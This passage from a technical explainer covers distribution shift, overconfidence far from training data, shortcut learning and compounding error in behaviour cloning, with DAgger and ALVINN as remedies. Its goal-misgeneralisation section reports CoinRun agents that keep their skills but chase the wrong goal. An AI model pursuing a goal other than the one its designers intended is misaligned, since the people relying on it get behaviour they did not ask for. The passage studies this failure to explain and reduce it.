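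Earlier training can also supply the preference. Aguilar and colleagues gave one period of a sine wave to TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many other time series. Its forecast of the next period had an error of 8.9%, compared with 156% for a network trained from scratch. But when the data came from a polynomial that closely imitates a sine wave over that period, TimesFM again forecast a sine wave, with an error of 99.8%. Its preference for waves is useful because waves are much more common in the world than ninth-degree polynomials. As Arjovsky puts it, generalising out of distribution is impossible without assumptions about the task.

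### What average error can guarantee

A low average error under the training distribution does guarantee something about other distributions, and a short calculation shows how much. Let $P$ be the training distribution, with density $p$, and $Q$ the new one, with density $q$. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on input $x$, which could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \int \ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int \ell(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ell(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

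The expected loss under $Q$ is the expected loss under $P$ with each input weighted by the *density ratio* $q/p$, which measures how much more common the input is under $Q$ than under $P$. The calculation divides by $p$, so $p$ must be above zero wherever $q$ is. It also assumes covariate shift, since the loss on each input must stay the same.

If the ratio never exceeds 20, the expected loss can grow by at most a factor of 20, so an error rate of 1% can rise as high as 20%. It reaches 20% only if every mistake falls on inputs that have become 20 times as common. If the mistakes are uncorrelated with the ratio, the error rate stays at 1%, because the average of the ratio under $P$ is always 1.

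The lane-keeping car is likely to make more mistakes where the ratio is large, because the program has had least practice with offsets that are rare in the log. A program that steers wrongly only beyond 0.5 m has an error rate of 1.2% in the careful driver's states but 32% in the clumsier policy's. The ratio between those two distributions is already about 14,500 at 1 m and grows without limit further out, so no error rate on the careful driver's states, however small, would give this simple kind of guarantee for the clumsier policy.

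The identity is also the basis of *importance reweighting*, a standard correction for covariate shift that Sinha and colleagues describe as the most elementary approach. Engineers who know both densities can weight each recorded loss by $q/p$ and average the results to estimate the loss under $Q$. The estimate is correct on average across logs, but it can be useless for a single log. Nearly every log of 10,000 states lacks an offset beyond 1 m, so its estimate omits mistakes at those offsets. In the rare log with such an offset, a single mistake at 1 m would add 145 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

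Where the training distribution $P$ has zero density, the loss contributes nothing to the average over $P$, so a low training average doesn't limit how large the loss can be there. If 5% of the test distribution $Q$ lies in such a region, the program could be wrong on all of it. With an unbounded loss such as squared error, even a tiny probability there could make the average loss over $Q$ arbitrarily large. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that most theory on transferring models between distributions doesn't cover training and test inputs that come from separate regions.

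### Confident answers far from the data

A classifier usually reports a confidence along with its answer. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for ReLU networks, this confidence eventually rises rather than falling as inputs move farther from the training data.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and in each one its score for every class is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it moves outward along a straight line and eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, each class's score changes at a steady rate, and unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's lead over the others grows without limit. The network turns scores into confidences with the *softmax*, which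 raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. As the lead grows, the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. With two classes, a lead of 7 already gives a confidence of 99.9%.

Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median scaling factor was only 1.5. For three networks trained on colour photographs it was between 8 and 28. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because a pixel's brightness has a maximum and the theorem needs inputs without limits. On valid images the networks were less extreme:

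| Network trained on | Images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | New digits of the same kind | 99% |
| | Handwritten letters | 82% |
| | Clothing | 65% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | New photographs of the same kind | 95% |
| | House numbers | 80% |
| | Smoothed random noise | 83% |

Both networks were less confident on unfamiliar images, but their confidence fell far too little. They choose among ten classes, so confidence should be about 10% when a network has no basis for choosing. When the researchers searched near the noise images for versions that raised confidence, they found images that looked nothing like digits or animals but received nearly 100% confidence.

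The fall in confidence seems to be part of a wider pattern. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with various shifts. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended towards a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that guess is 10% for each class. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the fixed numbers that each layer adds. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered to mislead the network.

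This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns inputs scaled without limit, whereas most of the shifts Kang and colleagues studied are ones a camera or a writer could produce. A cautious output does not always lead to a cautious action. In one of their tasks, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. A blind guess among ten classes scores −3.5 points on average, so a network trained to predict the points for each option abstained more often as the images became stranger. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

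Newer work confirms that a network can be highly confident on inputs far from its training data, and that this depends on the network's design. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) describes how to construct synthetic images far from the training data that a network still classifies with high confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents the arbitrarily high confidence described by the theorem. As a ReLU network's input moves away from the data, the predicted probability shifts from the original classes to the extra one.

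### Features that predict the answer only in training

An ordinary-looking input can mislead a model that relies on a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but no longer does. Researchers call the link between such a feature and the answer a *spurious correlation*, and a model's reliance on it *shortcut learning*. In Arjovsky's thought experiment, a network learns to tell cows from camels using images in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network can do well on these images by looking at the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow at the beach.

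Arjovsky also gives a numerical version, which shows why training prefers the wrong feature. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$, and let $X_2$ be an effect of $Y$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + \text{noise}$$

where $X_1$ and both noises have variance 1. If $\beta = 10$ in training, the best prediction of $Y$ is $(X_1 + 10X_2)/101$, which almost ignores the cause. Its mean squared error is 0.01, compared with 1 for a prediction from $X_1$ alone, so any method that minimises average error will choose it. If $\beta$ changes to −10, its error rises to 7.9. Always guessing zero would give an error of 2, while the prediction from $X_1$ alone still has an error of 1. The correct prediction for a given pair $(X_1, X_2)$ has changed here, so this is concept shift, and a density ratio over the inputs alone would not have bounded the damage.

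In the cow example, an animal's shape always identifies it, while the background is right perhaps 90% of the time. A system trained on unlimited data would therefore learn to use the shape, but one trained on limited data may not. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small ReLU network that must learn whether two binary inputs differ, which can't be determined from either input alone. The data also contain a simpler feature that correlates with the answer. The paper proves that under standard training the simpler feature competes with the real one and eventually suppresses it, and that it inevitably dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible.

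A model doesn't always use a spurious correlation in its data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested five correlations deliberately planted in sets of recordings, one of them involving the sound of wind, and found shortcut learning in four of the five cases. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learn a shortcut more easily when its correlation with the answer is stronger. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with altered backgrounds, a network trained from scratch learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly.

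Shortcuts are hard to notice because they work on most examples. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image texture, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical data among known shortcuts, and warns that high average accuracy can hide unacceptable accuracy for particular groups. Data from several sources can help expose shortcuts. If the background matches the animal in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, Arjovsky suggests treating that variation as a hint that the background is unreliable.

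### Goal misgeneralisation

A system that acts can also remain skilful but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

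They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps the abilities it learned but acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one its designers used. In training, going right and getting the coin earned exactly the same reward, so the reward underdetermined the goal, just as data points can underdetermine a curve. Going right appears to be easier to learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain how a model can draw the wrong general lesson from its training.

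In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59% of the altered levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often an agent collects the coin in passing, did so in 56%, so it would be misleading to treat the 59% alone as partial success. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why varying some of the training levels may still not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always follows the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 from its average score, so training that stops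 within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce that agent.

This shows only that the failure can happen, so they also trained agents to control a mouse searching mazes for cheese. When the cheese was usually in one corner, agents learned to go to the corner unless at least about 10% of training levels had the cheese somewhere else. When the false clue was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. They then tried training methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and replay those levels more often. In the corner task, all of these methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of training levels had it outside the corner. In a harder task with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong.

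The goals that agents acquire this way follow patterns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one or two kinds of coloured shape in mazes, then tested them on pairs of objects they had never seen together. They fitted a single score for each object using some of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often. Agents often still sought an object they had learned to seek early in training, even after later training on something else.

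It is harder to predict which learned preferences an agent will carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Both experiments used image-based agents in mazes, yet the preferences differed, so it would be unwise to predict a third agent's preference without testing it.

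### When unfamiliar inputs cause no trouble

Models often do better than this suggests. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees add a penalty for the difference between the training and test distributions, and that networks in scientific computing often generalise much further than those guarantees imply. The paper uses the regularity of the target function to derive how far a network can reliably extrapolate. A strong enough regularity assumption rules out wild continuations like the polynomial that was off by 21,800, but we need to know that the assumption holds.

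Broader training data is the most dependable help. Sinha and colleagues report that performance under shift often improves most when engineers train larger models on larger and more varied datasets and build in knowledge of the task. Variety makes fewer inputs unfamiliar and breaks up correlations that the model could otherwise use as shortcuts. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. This was real generalisation, because the other four-fifths had never held a coin during training. The amount of variety needed differs from task to task. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent continued to rely on the goal's usual location until the goal could appear across a fairly large region.

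A model's performance can also vary within a single shift. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed ones did fairly well on 0 to 5 and on 8, but poorly on 6, 7 and 9. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* finds no training method that greatly improves performance across all kinds of shift, and recommends finding out where a given model works.

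Learned systems can also fail on familiar inputs. Hein and colleagues' network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, misclassified 32% of the ordinary test images. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 9%, but when they altered its test images to mislead it, changing no pixel by more than a tenth of its range, its average confidence was almost 100%.

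## Why do imitating controllers drift into unfamiliar states?

When a cloned policy steers badly, the car moves, and the policy's next input is a state that its own mistake helped to produce.

### From one mistake to the next

In the toy lane-keeping example, the careful driver removes half of the car's offset from the centre each second. Suppose a policy cloned from the driver's log corrects too little, especially further from the centre, where it had fewer examples. The table compares the driver and the policy over the same four sideways pushes, starting 0.3 m off centre. The last column gives the expected number of states in the 10,000-state log that are further from the centre than the policy's car.

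| Second | Push | Driver's offset | Policy's correction | Policy's offset | Logged states further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.30 m | | 0.30 m | 1,336 |
| 1 | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 0.05 m | 0.40 m | 455 |
| 2 | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 0.05 m | 0.50 m | 124 |
| 3 | 0.20 m | 0.35 m | none | 0.70 m | 5 |
| 4 | 0.15 m | 0.33 m | none | 0.85 m | 0.2 |

The first mistake happens in a familiar state. At 0.3 m the policy corrects by 5 cm where the driver would have corrected by 15 cm, which would be a small error on a held-out test. But the mistake leaves the car where there are fewer examples, so the next correction is worse. By the fourth second the car is starting to cross the line, a state that is probably missing from the log because the driver never gets past 0.35 m.

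This growth of small mistakes is *compounding error*. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same sequence in robots that learn from demonstrations.

The first mistake can come from missing information rather than a shortage of examples. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) examines demonstrations in which a person guides a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. When the gripper reaches the handle, the person waits for several steps before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the wait, so a policy that receives only the current observation has no information about how long it has waited, and it starts to pull at a random time. On a held-out demonstration, this policy predicted the person's actions about as well as one that used an older observation, except around the pause.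 When it controlled the arm, it left the demonstrator's path at the pause and ended up in out-of-distribution states.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage compounding error can do. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the demonstrator $\pi^*$, averaged over the demonstrator's states. Then

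$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The proof is short if the demonstrator is deterministic. Until its first mistake, the policy acts exactly as the demonstrator would, so it stays in the demonstrator's states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate on the demonstrator's states at that step. Training doesn't guarantee how the policy behaves after a mistake, so the bound assumes the worst possible cost for the rest of the run, which is at most $T$. The $\varepsilon_t$ average $\varepsilon$, so adding up $\varepsilon_t \times T$ over all $T$ steps gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

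In the simplest bad case, the policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake at each step, and every step from then on is wrong. Step $t$ is right only if the first $t$ steps all went well, so the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]$$

The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Its last row is an hour's driving at four steps a second.

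| Steps | Wrong steps if mistakes don't affect later steps | Wrong steps if the first mistake is permanent | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 14,400 | 14.4 | 13,401 | 207,360 |

While $T\varepsilon$ is small, the number of wrong steps is about half of $T^2\varepsilon$, so a run ten times as long has nearly a hundred times as many. The growth slows once most runs contain a mistake, since a run of $T$ steps can't have more than $T$ wrong ones. For an hour's drive, the bound is far larger than $T$, so it doesn't narrow the possible number of wrong steps.

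A policy that is right 99.9% of the time in held-out tests could therefore spend 93% of the hour making mistakes. In less extreme cases, mistakes also grow faster than the number of steps. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which a program receives its own previous output as input. Their formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000 for the same $\varepsilon$. The second total is lower than the 368 expected without recovery because the formula matches a process in which a second mistake cancels the first.

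### Mistakes that can be undone

Most steering mistakes do much less harm than scraping the barrier, which may put the car out of action for the rest of the run. If the driver misses one correction at 0.4 m, the car ends up 0.2 m further out than it would have been. The driver then halves that excess every second, to 0.1 m, 0.05 m and so on, so it adds up to 0.4 metre-seconds whether the drive lasts a minute or an hour.

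Ross and colleagues make this exact with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Their bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

If the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If each mistake in the example above caused five wrong steps instead of ruining the run, the expected number of wrong steps in 1,000 would be about 5 instead of 368. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

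There is a catch, which is that $\varepsilon$ has changed its meaning. In this second bound it is the error rate on the states that the *learned policy* reaches. The careful driver could easily steer back from 1 m off centre, so the mistake is recoverable in the sense of $u$. But the log almost certainly has no example of the driver doing so, and behaviour cloning can't ensure that the policy knows how. (DAgger, a method that asks the demonstrator for the right action in states the policy has reached, is designed to close this gap.)

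In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) directly tested how well cloned policies recover from errors, using robot policies trained on demonstrations of simulated tasks such as lifting, inserting and opening drawers. In each test, Goyal ran two copies of a policy from the same state with the same random draws, and disturbed one copy's first action by about the policy's typical error. Both copies then chose a new action at every step. In each task, the gap between the copies clearly shrank, at a rate of at least a halving over 24 steps, for only 3 to 88 of the tested states, and did not for hundreds of others. Choosing a new action at every step often stopped the gap from clearly growing, but rarely closed it.

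A robot can pick up a cup along many paths, so a gap between two copies doesn't mean the task has failed. Still, the demonstrators could presumably have corrected most of these disturbances, so a small $u$ seems to protect poorly when the policy hasn't learned to make those corrections itself.

### Does a long horizon really hurt?

For over a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to expect behaviour cloning to do badly on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenged this by examining how performance depends on $T$ when the number of complete demonstrations is fixed, rather than when $\varepsilon$ is fixed, as in the quadratic bound.

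Their analysis concerns training with the *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave the demonstrator's action. The loss is infinite if that probability is zero. A simplified version of the argument shows why the horizon can drop out. Suppose there are $N$ deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. Minimising the loss then picks a candidate that agrees with the demonstrator at every step of all $n$ demonstrations.

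Now take a candidate that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in a share $q$ of runs. The probability that it agrees throughout all $n$ demonstrations is $(1-q)^n$, which is at most $e^{-qn}$. With $N$ candidates, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen one satisfies

$$q \le \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound doesn't depend on how long the runs are. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, we can be 99% sure that the chosen policy departs from the demonstrator in at most 1.8% of runs.

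If the controller never departs from the demonstrator's behaviour during a run, it earns what the demonstrator would have earned. So if the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, and a departure occurs with probability $q$, the expected loss is at most $qR$. When each of the $T$ steps can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$, and for a fixed $q$ the bound grows linearly with $T$. If the total reward is instead normalised to at most 1, the bound is $q$ for a run of any length.

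This is compatible with the quadratic bound. Suppose the policy departs in 1.8% of runs, and each of those runs contains one state where it disagrees with the demonstrator. Then $\varepsilon$ is $0.018/T$, and $T^2\varepsilon$ is $0.018\,T$, which is also linear in $T$. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so $\varepsilon$ falls as $T$ rises.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained cloned policies for various horizons, with normalised rewards, on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on an Atari video game. The gap in performance between the policies and the demonstrator was largely independent of the horizon.

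The linear result assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic and that the program being trained can represent the demonstrator's policy. It also assumes that the program shares its parameters across time steps, meaning that it uses one rule throughout the run. With a separate rule for each of 100 steps, there would be $N^{100}$ combinations to choose from, and the calculation above would give an upper limit on $q$ of 139%, which is uninformative because $q$ cannot exceed 100%.

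The assumption about representation often fails in practice. For example, no memoryless program can exactly copy the policy of the person who pauses at the drawer. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators that know the exact state of a simulated walking robot, while the policy that copies them sees only recent camera images. On three such robots, a program that tried to infer the exact state from what the policy sees kept making errors. More demonstrations can't supply information that the images lack, so $\varepsilon$ stops falling. The paper's bound on the loss adds up the remaining uncertainty over every step, so it can grow with the horizon even when the total reward is normalised. Copying also became less competitive with reinforcement learning as Song and colleagues added more noise to the robots' motors.

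### When actions are continuous

Both bounds count an action as right only if it exactly matches the demonstrator's. That makes sense for a program that chooses a chess move or the next word. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, and a policy that outputs 2.01 degrees instead of 2 counts as wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the problem is general. From $n$ exact samples of a curve that is never too steep, a program can learn the curve to within an error of about $1/n$, yet in the worst case it is exactly right with probability zero, which makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 and the quadratic bound useless.

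With continuous actions, drift depends on how the size of a small error changes from step to step. In an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip, a small tilt grows unless someone corrects it. If an error of 0.01 grows by 10% a step, it reaches about 1.17 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. If errors instead shrink by 10% a step, the total never exceeds 0.1, even if the controller makes a new error of 0.01 at every step.

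Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some unstable systems, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid error that grows exponentially with the number of time steps, $T$. The demonstrator keeps these systems under control, and a program can learn the demonstrator's actions accurately on the states the demonstrator visits. But when the learned policy runs, its error can be about $2^T$ times as large, up to a ceiling. This holds even for policies that use memory or randomness, if the state has enough dimensions.

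Their more surprising result concerns stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the demonstrator controls it. Even in some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations can have an error about $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's states, again up to a ceiling. That factor is 132 at 100 steps and about 17,300 at 200. This holds for any training method that involves no further contact with the system or the demonstrator.

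### Two systems that the data cannot tell apart

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. The state has two parts, $p$ and $q$, and the action has two parts, $a$ and $b$. For one choice of the paper's constants, the next state is:

| | Next $p$ | Next $q$ | Demonstrator's $a$ | Demonstrator's $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $1.2p + 0.3q + a$ | $-0.3p + 0.6q + b$ | $-1.2p - 0.3q$ | $0.3p$ |
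| System 2 | $-0.95p + 0.3q + a$ | $0.6q + b$ | $0.95p - 0.3q$ | $0$ |

The demonstrations start with $p = 0$. In both systems the demonstrator chooses $a = -0.3q$ and $b = 0$, so $p$ stays at zero and $q$ shrinks by 40% a step. The two logs are the same, and neither contains an example of what to do when $p$ is not zero.

A policy that copies the log will use $a = -0.3q$, plus some response $kp$ that the log doesn't determine. The next $p$ is then $(1.2 + k)p$ in system 1 and $(-0.95 + k)p$ in system 2. For $p$ to shrink, $k$ must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1, and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2. The ranges don't overlap, so no value of $k$ works for both systems, and even the best compromise, $k = -0.125$, makes $p$ grow in magnitude by 7.5% a step in either one.

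Both systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would have been safe. In system 1, a positive $p$ pushes $q$ down, and $q$ then pulls $p$ back. The copied action $-0.3q$ cancels this pull. The demonstrator could safely cancel it because the demonstrator also corrected $p$ directly, but that correction does not appear in the log.

The full construction includes other starting states, in which the right first action is a complicated function that a finite log can't determine. The resulting error in the first action moves $p$ away from zero and then grows. Smoothness matters because a smooth policy is nearly a straight line close to $p = 0$, so a single number $k$ describes its response.

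When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this kind, the cloned policy performed worse when run as training went on, even though its held-out error fell. Random actions did better than every policy learned from the demonstrations.

Less simple policies can avoid exponential error growth. For example, if the next state is either $1.1x + u$ or $-1.1x + u$, where $u$ is the action, a policy that doesn't know which can alternate between $u = 1.1x$ and $u = -1.1x$. A wrong guess turns an error of 0.01 into 0.022, and the right one on the next step removes it. In the construction for stable systems, policies with abrupt changes, policies with randomness that depends on the state, and policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) can also avoid exponential growth. Even simple policies can avoid the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around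 the usual path, for instance because someone injected noise.

### Which result applies to which controller

How quickly errors grow also depends on what an action represents. Lazzati and colleagues consider systems in which a change in the state or the action changes the next state by at most the same amount, and policies whose action changes by at most as much as the state. In the worst case, the gap between the policy's state and the demonstrator's carries over to the next step and the policy's response to the gap adds as much again, so the gap doubles at every step. The loss can then grow as $2^T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the typical size of an action error. With a new error of 1 mm at each step, the gap would exceed a metre after ten steps.

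Many robot arms instead take a target position as their action. If the arm reaches the target almost at once, the next position is the action, and the previous gap affects that position only through the policy's response. The gap then grows by at most 1 mm a step, reaching at most 10 mm after ten steps. The gaps over a run again add up to roughly $T^2\varepsilon$.

A low-level controller pulls each joint of a robot arm gradually towards its commanded position, somewhat like a spring with a damper. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses how this affects cloned policies whose action errors are independent from step to step. The limit on failures is tightest with soft, heavily damped settings and loosest with stiff, lightly damped ones. Two robots can therefore fail at different rates even when their policies have the same held-out error.

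Some robot models round each continuous action to one from a fixed list, so that they can generate actions the way a language model generates words. A model can then match the expert's rounded actions exactly, but rounding adds an error to every action. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy meets a condition on how smoothly its action probabilities vary.

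| Controller | Extra cost over a run of $T$ steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses from a list of actions, with a fixed error rate $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrator's states | at most $T^2\varepsilon$ | Ross and Bagnell |
| The same, but the demonstrator can quickly undo any mistake, and $\varepsilon$ holds on the policy's own states | at most $uT\varepsilon$ | Ross and colleagues |
| Can represent a deterministic demonstrator exactly, shares parameters across steps, and trains with logarithmic loss on a fixed number of demonstrations | linear in $T$ for dense rewards; independent of $T$ if total reward is normalised | Foster and colleagues |
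| Smooth, deterministic and memoryless, with continuous actions, in a stable system | can grow as $1.05^T$ | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Any policy learned only from demonstrations, with continuous actions, in an unstable system | can grow as $2^T$ | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Sends target positions that the robot reaches almost at once | can grow as about $T^2$ | Lazzati and colleagues |
| Rounds continuous actions to a list, in a stable system, with a smooth enough policy | polynomial in $T$ | Cao and Xie |

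The exponential results describe the worst system that fits the assumptions, and a particular robot may be much easier to control. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and Foster and colleagues found that the horizon had little effect there. The lane-keeping car fits neither of the simple cases, because if it points slightly to the left and nobody steers, its offset grows by the same amount each second instead of by the same percentage.

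Goyal's measurements also suggest that exponential growth in error may not last long in practice. Goyal disturbed a single action in a recorded demonstration and replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In a lifting task, the error was clearly growing for 70% of states when measured over the first 8 steps, but for only 21% when measured over 24. The error typically rose sharply in the first few steps and then levelled off. It rarely shrank, so the robot usually stayed off the demonstrated path.

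## How can training data cover the states a controller will reach?

The careful driver's log has almost no examples of steering back from 1 m off centre, because the driver doesn't let the car drift that far. At the rate the normal curve implies, more of the same driving would supply about one example every 120 hours, so engineers need other ways to get them.

### Shifted views

Pomerleau describes an early solution in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It learned to predict a person's steering direction from 30-by-32-pixel camera images while the person drove the van for five minutes at about 4 miles an hour. Pomerleau saw that a person who stays in the middle of the road never shows the network how to return to the middle.

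Software made 14 more images from each camera image, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 m to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. Each new image was paired with the steering direction that would bring the displaced van to the point the person was assumed to be heading for, a fixed distance ahead. Applied to the careful driver's log of 10,000 records, with sideways shifts spread evenly over the same range, this method would add 140,000 records, about 29,000 of them over 1 m off centre.

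ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, for as much as half a mile at a time. Pomerleau gives no results for a network trained without the shifted views, so it's hard to say how much they contributed.

The method depends on the altered images looking realistic. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes software that moves nearby parts of the road further across the image than distant parts, to keep the perspective correct. Decades later, comma.ai found that a policy can learn to infer the correction from flaws in shifted images.

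Shifted views also cover only the changes that someone thought to include. On a dirt road with a ditch on the right, one ALVINN network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. On the way back the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. Passing cars were also poorly covered, because a four-minute training drive includes few or none. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992), Pomerleau modelled the appearance of such rare events and added them to the training images. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove for 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles an hour.

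In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to stair-climbing robots that use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They merge neighbouring scans into a dense map, compute what the sensor would have measured from a slightly different position, and label the result with points along the human operator's path. The displaced positions stay within a set safety margin of the original.

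### DAgger

Instead of guessing which states the policy will reach, engineers can let it drive and find out. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. The demonstrator drives, and the engineers train a first policy on the log.
2. The newest policy drives, and the logger records the states it reaches.
3. The demonstrator gives the right action for each of those states.
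4. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the policy lets the car drift to an offset of 0.85 m, the driver's correction for that state, which is to halve the offset, goes into the training set. In step 2, the demonstrator can also take control at randomly chosen time steps, as long as the share of such steps shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

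The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, in which a program makes a series of decisions and learns from each outcome. Let $L_i$ be the average loss of the policy from round $i$ on the states that it reaches itself. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average loss that the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, would have had on the states from all $N$ rounds. If every new policy is the best fit to all the data so far, then

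$$\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_N}{N} \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

where $\gamma_N$, the average *regret*, shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so at least one has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on its own states. That is the kind of error rate that the bound for recoverable mistakes needs. After roughly $uT$ rounds, some policy satisfies

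$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

where $u$ is again the most that one mistake can cost if the demonstrator then takes over.

The proof assumes a bounded, strongly convex loss, which a linear controller with squared error can satisfy but a deep network generally can't. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator can give the right action in any state the policy reaches. And $\varepsilon_N$ is small only if a single policy can match the demonstrator in all the collected states, including the unusual ones that early policies reached, so more rounds won't help if no policy can do this.

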